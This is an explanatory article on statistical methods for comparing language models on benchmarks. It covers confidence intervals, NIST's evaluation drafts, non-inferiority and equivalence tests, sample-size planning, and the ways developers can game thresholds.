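A model with an ability of 3 has an 88% chance of correctly answering an item with a difficulty of 1 and a 27% chance with a difficulty of 4. Recht and colleagues used a similar idea to explain why image classifiers kept their ranking on harder images. The mixed model usually treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the results.

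The researchers applied the method to 22 leading language models on three tests: GPQA Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows that on GPQA Diamond the mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether the results support a claim that one model is better depends on which accuracy the claim refers to.

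The method also provides information about the questions. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the difficulty ratings assigned by question writers poorly predicted which questions the models found difficult. A set of the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but the scores varied for different reasons. Questions in a task about simple tables varied more in difficulty, while those in a task about logical fallacies produced less consistent results when the models answered the same question repeatedly. More runs per question would therefore do more to steady the fallacy scores, while more questions would do more to steady the table scores.

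The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version above gives each model a single ability, so it can't represent one model being better at chemistry and the other at physics. If the models differ in this way, the formula will understate the uncertainty in the lead. Keller and colleagues note that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, and for an important decision evaluators should also report the simpler paired calculation.

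### NIST's drafts and private tests

AI 800-3 covers the statistical analysis, while its companion document, AI 800-2, covers the whole process of running a benchmark, from choosing it to reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2 in January 2026 as an initial public draft of voluntary practices, open for comment until 31 March. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results.

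Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports these practices but argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, where the draft treats them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Two models could both score 90%, with one always failing the same tenth of tasks and the other failing unpredictably. A company could send the first model's problem tasks to a person, but it wouldn't know which of the second model's tasks to send.

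In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on AI 800-2 and still cites it as a draft. The network consists of government bodies from ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. *Best Practice* advises independent evaluators to check whether a test is saturated, calculate its statistical power and keep test items private to reduce the risk of memorised answers. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for when a higher score is enough to call one model better.

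Also in July, NIST (2026) launched AITE, a programme that tests AI models on data that NIST keeps private. Developers submit models, and other organisations supply datasets. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard with a measure of uncertainty for each score. The programme is in the first of four phases. It started with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. At launch it had results from only one model, so there was no lead of one model over another to assess. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists August as the start of the evaluation period.

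Keeping test data private protects against memorisation, but it doesn't make a small test more precise or representative. NIST's *FAQs* warn that, with so few datasets, readers should not expect similar results on new data and tasks.

Two more drafts followed. NIST took comments on a broader evaluation framework, AI 200-2, from August to October. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do a task. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

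### Error bars in developers' charts

The evidence on how often developers showed intervals in 2026 is anecdotal. Anthropic's system cards give a margin of error for many safety scores, while OpenAI's August update on two ChatGPT models reported which differences were significant but gave no intervals. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, welcomes a recent increase in error bars but finds that almost all show one standard error either side of the score. The only report Arawjo had come across that used 95% intervals was METR's on time horizons.

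An error bar of one standard error on each side covers the true score only about 68% of the time, but many readers treat it as nearly certain to. If two models have equal standard errors and were tested on separate items, their one-standard-error bars stop overlapping when the scores are two standard errors apart. That gap is only 1.41 times the standard error of the difference, which gives a p-value of 0.16. With 95% intervals, requiring no overlap is too strict, because the bars separate only at a p-value of about 0.006. Plotting the difference itself with a paired interval avoids both problems.

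Many charts also don't explain what their error bars mean. Scale AI's leaderboard labels them only as a "range". Anthropic has said that some of its error bars come from resampling within problems. If that was the only resampling, the bars show how much the model's answers vary on the same problems, but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Arawjo suggests bars that fade gradually beyond the 95% interval, because in experiments, readers drew more accurate conclusions from gradual edges than from sharp ones.

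### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

A new drug that is cheaper or has fewer side effects is worth prescribing as long as it doesn't work much worse than the old one. Medical researchers therefore choose between several kinds of test. Most of them depend on a *margin*, the smallest difference that would matter for the decision, which the researchers set before the trial.

The tests all use the interval for the difference between the two treatments, or here between two models. In the 500-item example, B's lead was 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to 2.96. With a margin of one point, the same results give different answers to different questions:

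| Test | Question | Where the whole interval must lie | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | Is B better than A? | Above 0 | Not shown |
| Superiority by a margin | Is B more than 1 point better? | Above 1 | Not shown |
| Non-inferiority | Is B less than 1 point worse? | Above −1 | Shown, barely |
| Equivalence | Are A and B within 1 point of each other? | Between −1 and 1 | Not shown |

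By convention, an equivalence test uses a 90% interval because it consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Here that interval runs from −0.64 to 2.64. B's success on non-inferiority is fragile, because if B had lost one more item, its interval would have started at −1.2 and it would have failed.

A developer who wants to replace a working model with a more expensive one should require superiority, preferably by a margin that justifies the extra cost. Non-inferiority suits a cheaper or faster replacement. It also suits routine updates and safety tests, where the main concern is that the new model might be worse. Equivalence suits cases where a difference in either direction would be a problem, such as when a developer compresses a model to run on cheaper hardware and wants to rely on the original's test results.

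The choice between a superiority test and a non-inferiority test matters most for safety, because a superiority test on a few dozen prompts will usually find no significant difference. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a new model passes all of 57 prompts, its failure rate could still be 5.3%, so the test cannot rule out that it fails two points more often than the old model. Ruling that out would take about 150 prompts without a failure.

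Non-inferiority tests can let performance decline gradually when developers use them repeatedly. If each of five successive models is 0.8 points worse than the one before, each is within a one-point margin of its predecessor, but the last is 4 points worse than the original. Medical researchers call this biocreep. Developers can prevent it by comparing every new model with the same original reference as well as with its predecessor.

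### A decision worked through

Suppose a company uses model A to answer 100,000 customer questions a month. Switching to model B would save $10,000 a month, and each wrong answer costs about $10 to fix. B could therefore make up to 1,000 more errors a month than A, or one more per 100 questions, before the saving disappeared. The question is whether B is non-inferior to A, with a margin of one percentage point.

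The company first needs to know how often the models disagree. In the 500-item test, 5% of items were discordant. If the models are truly equal, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.05}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}900$$

Detecting a true one-point lead with a superiority test takes almost the same number of items as showing non-inferiority. Miller's planning formula uses the variance of the item-by-item differences, which with a one-point lead is 0.05 − 0.01², or 0.0499. Showing equivalence takes about 4,300 items. If B is equally good, a new 500-item test would show non-inferiority just 17% of the time.

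The 3,900 is a starting point. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were:

| Change to the plan | Items needed |
|---|---|
| None | 3,900 |
| The true discordant share is 3.4% or 7.3%, the ends of its 95% interval | 2,700 or 5,700 |
| Items come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.1 in B's advantage | 5,500 |
| Five candidates compete to replace A | 5,800 |
| 7.4% of items turn out to be faulty, as on MedQA | 4,200 |
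| Each model answers every item five times | about 2,000 |

**Several candidates.** If the company tests five candidates that are all just bad enough to reject, and their results are independent, at least one will pass by luck about 12% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single candidate. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but just as valid. It tests the smallest p-value against a fifth of the usual level, the next against a quarter, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in its framework for evaluating diagnostic AI.

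The company could also use one test to pick the best candidate and a fresh test to check it. The second test involves only one comparison, so it needs no correction, and its score avoids the inflation in the winner's first score.

Requiring a model to pass every one of several tests raises the risk of rejecting a good model, though not the risk of approving a bad one. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing them all.

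**Repeated runs.** The last row of the table assumes that, of the 0.05 variance, 0.02 comes from differences between the models' chances of answering each item correctly and 0.015 from each model's random choice of words. Miller's formula divides only the random part by the number of runs, so five runs per item reduce the total variance to 0.026. That roughly halves the number of items needed but raises the number of answers from 3,900 to about 10,000 per model. Even unlimited runs would reduce the number of items needed only to about 1,600.

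Setting the temperature to zero, so that a model gives the same answer every time, is not a substitute for averaging over repeated runs. Miller shows that it can turn random variation between answers to the same item into variation between items, which more runs cannot average out.

**Faulty items.** The company can concentrate its audit on items where at least one model was marked wrong. If the larger test follows the pattern of the 500-item one, there will be about 390 of these, 195 with both models marked wrong and 195 with only one marked wrong. Both models will be marked right on the other 3,510 or so. Reviewers should check all of the roughly 390 items without knowing which model gave which answer. They should also check a random sample of the rest to see whether the marking accepts wrong answers.

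The company should draw the test items at random from recent customer questions that neither developer could have used in training. If it plans to use model B in a second country, it also needs a separate sample from that country, because results from one population may not hold in another. Hospitals need external validation for the same reason.

Now suppose B wins 95 of the 3,900 items and loses 100. Its lead is −0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.83 to 0.57. The interval lies above −1 point, so the company can switch to B even though B had the lower score. B would still have passed with a net loss of up to about 11 items.

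### What each practice fixes

More items reduce chance error, but many of the faults in published comparisons have other causes:

| Fault | Practice that fixes it | Would more items of the same kind fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few items | Calculate the number needed beforehand | Yes |
| Items share passages or templates | Clustered standard errors and more groups | Only if they come from new groups |
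| Answers change from run to run | Repeated runs | Yes |
| Several models or tests, with only the best reported | Holm's correction or a fresh confirming test | No |
| Wrong answer keys or faulty graders | Blind audit | No |
| Models have seen the items | Fresh, private items | No |
| Real users differ from the test data | External test set | No |
| A lead is significant but too small to matter | Margin fixed in advance | No |
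| "No significant difference" read as "no worse" | Non-inferiority or equivalence test | No |

### When there are too few items

Many evaluators cannot get 3,900 good items. Rare diseases have few patients, and experts may need hours to write one difficult problem.

Harder items can help when scores are near the ceiling, because they leave more room for models to differ. If they widen a true lead from one point to three and raise the share of items that only one model gets right from 5% to 15%, the number of items needed falls to about 1,300. But that lead applies only to hard items. If those make up a fifth of real use and the models are equal on the rest, a three-point lead amounts to 0.6 points overall.

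Evaluators can also pool several tests of the same skill. Six tests of 650 items each provide 3,900 items, and adding up the wins and losses across them gives much more information than counting how many of the six tests each model won. The evaluator should choose the tests and their weights beforehand and check that the lead is similar on each. An average lead over tests of unrelated skills may not correspond to any real use.

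In a *staged release*, a company gives the new model to a small share of users first to gather evidence from real use. If each request goes to only one model, the comparison is unpaired, and with scores of 92% and 93%, detecting the lead with 80% power would take about 10,900 requests per model. If both models answer every request but users see only A's answer, the comparison is paired and 3,900 requests are enough. The company needs to decide in advance when it will look at the results, because checking every day and stopping at the first significant difference produces many false alarms. A staged release is suitable for finding errors that the company can correct, but it is a poor way to learn about irreversible harms.

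When the results cannot separate two models, the evaluator should report the interval and make no claim about which is better. A company can still choose between them, for example by price or speed.

### Objections

Cost is the most practical objection. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to weigh the number of items and runs against their budgets, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. A paired comparison can be cheaper than it looks, because items on which both models give the same answer cannot affect the lead. On a test with short, definite answers, a person needs to mark only the items on which the answers differ, at most about 390 of 3,900 in the example above. This does not work for long written answers. If a full test would still cost more than a wrong choice between the models, the company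 is right not to run it, but it should not then claim to know which model is better.

A company that deploys a model needs to know its generalized accuracy, because the model will receive new requests. Some researchers object that a benchmark is a fixed list and not a sample, but this is right only for claims about benchmark accuracy. A stronger objection is that test writers rarely choose items at random, as Bean and colleagues found. That is a reason to collect better samples and to treat the width of the confidence interval as a minimum.

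A statistically significant lead may also be too small to matter. Anthropic found a significant difference of 0.1 points between two models on 70,000 harmful requests but judged the models equally safe. Evaluators can address this by setting a margin, the largest difference they would consider negligible, before the test. If Anthropic had set a margin of half a point beforehand, an equivalence test would probably have supported its judgement, and readers would not have had to rely on the company's own reading of the answers.

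A developer could game a fixed threshold by choosing a generous margin, stopping testing as soon as the model passes, or running several tests and reporting only one. Publishing the margin, the number of items and the choice of test beforehand makes such gaming easier to detect, and using an outside evaluator with private items helps prevent it.

On a saturated test, one so easy that every model scores above 99.5%, any two models will score within one point of each other, so a developer could "prove" non-inferiority without learning anything about harder requests. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial could not have distinguished an effective drug from a useless one. One safeguard is to run the same items on a model known to be worse than A. If the test cannot show that this model is worse, its results are not evidence that B is as good as A.
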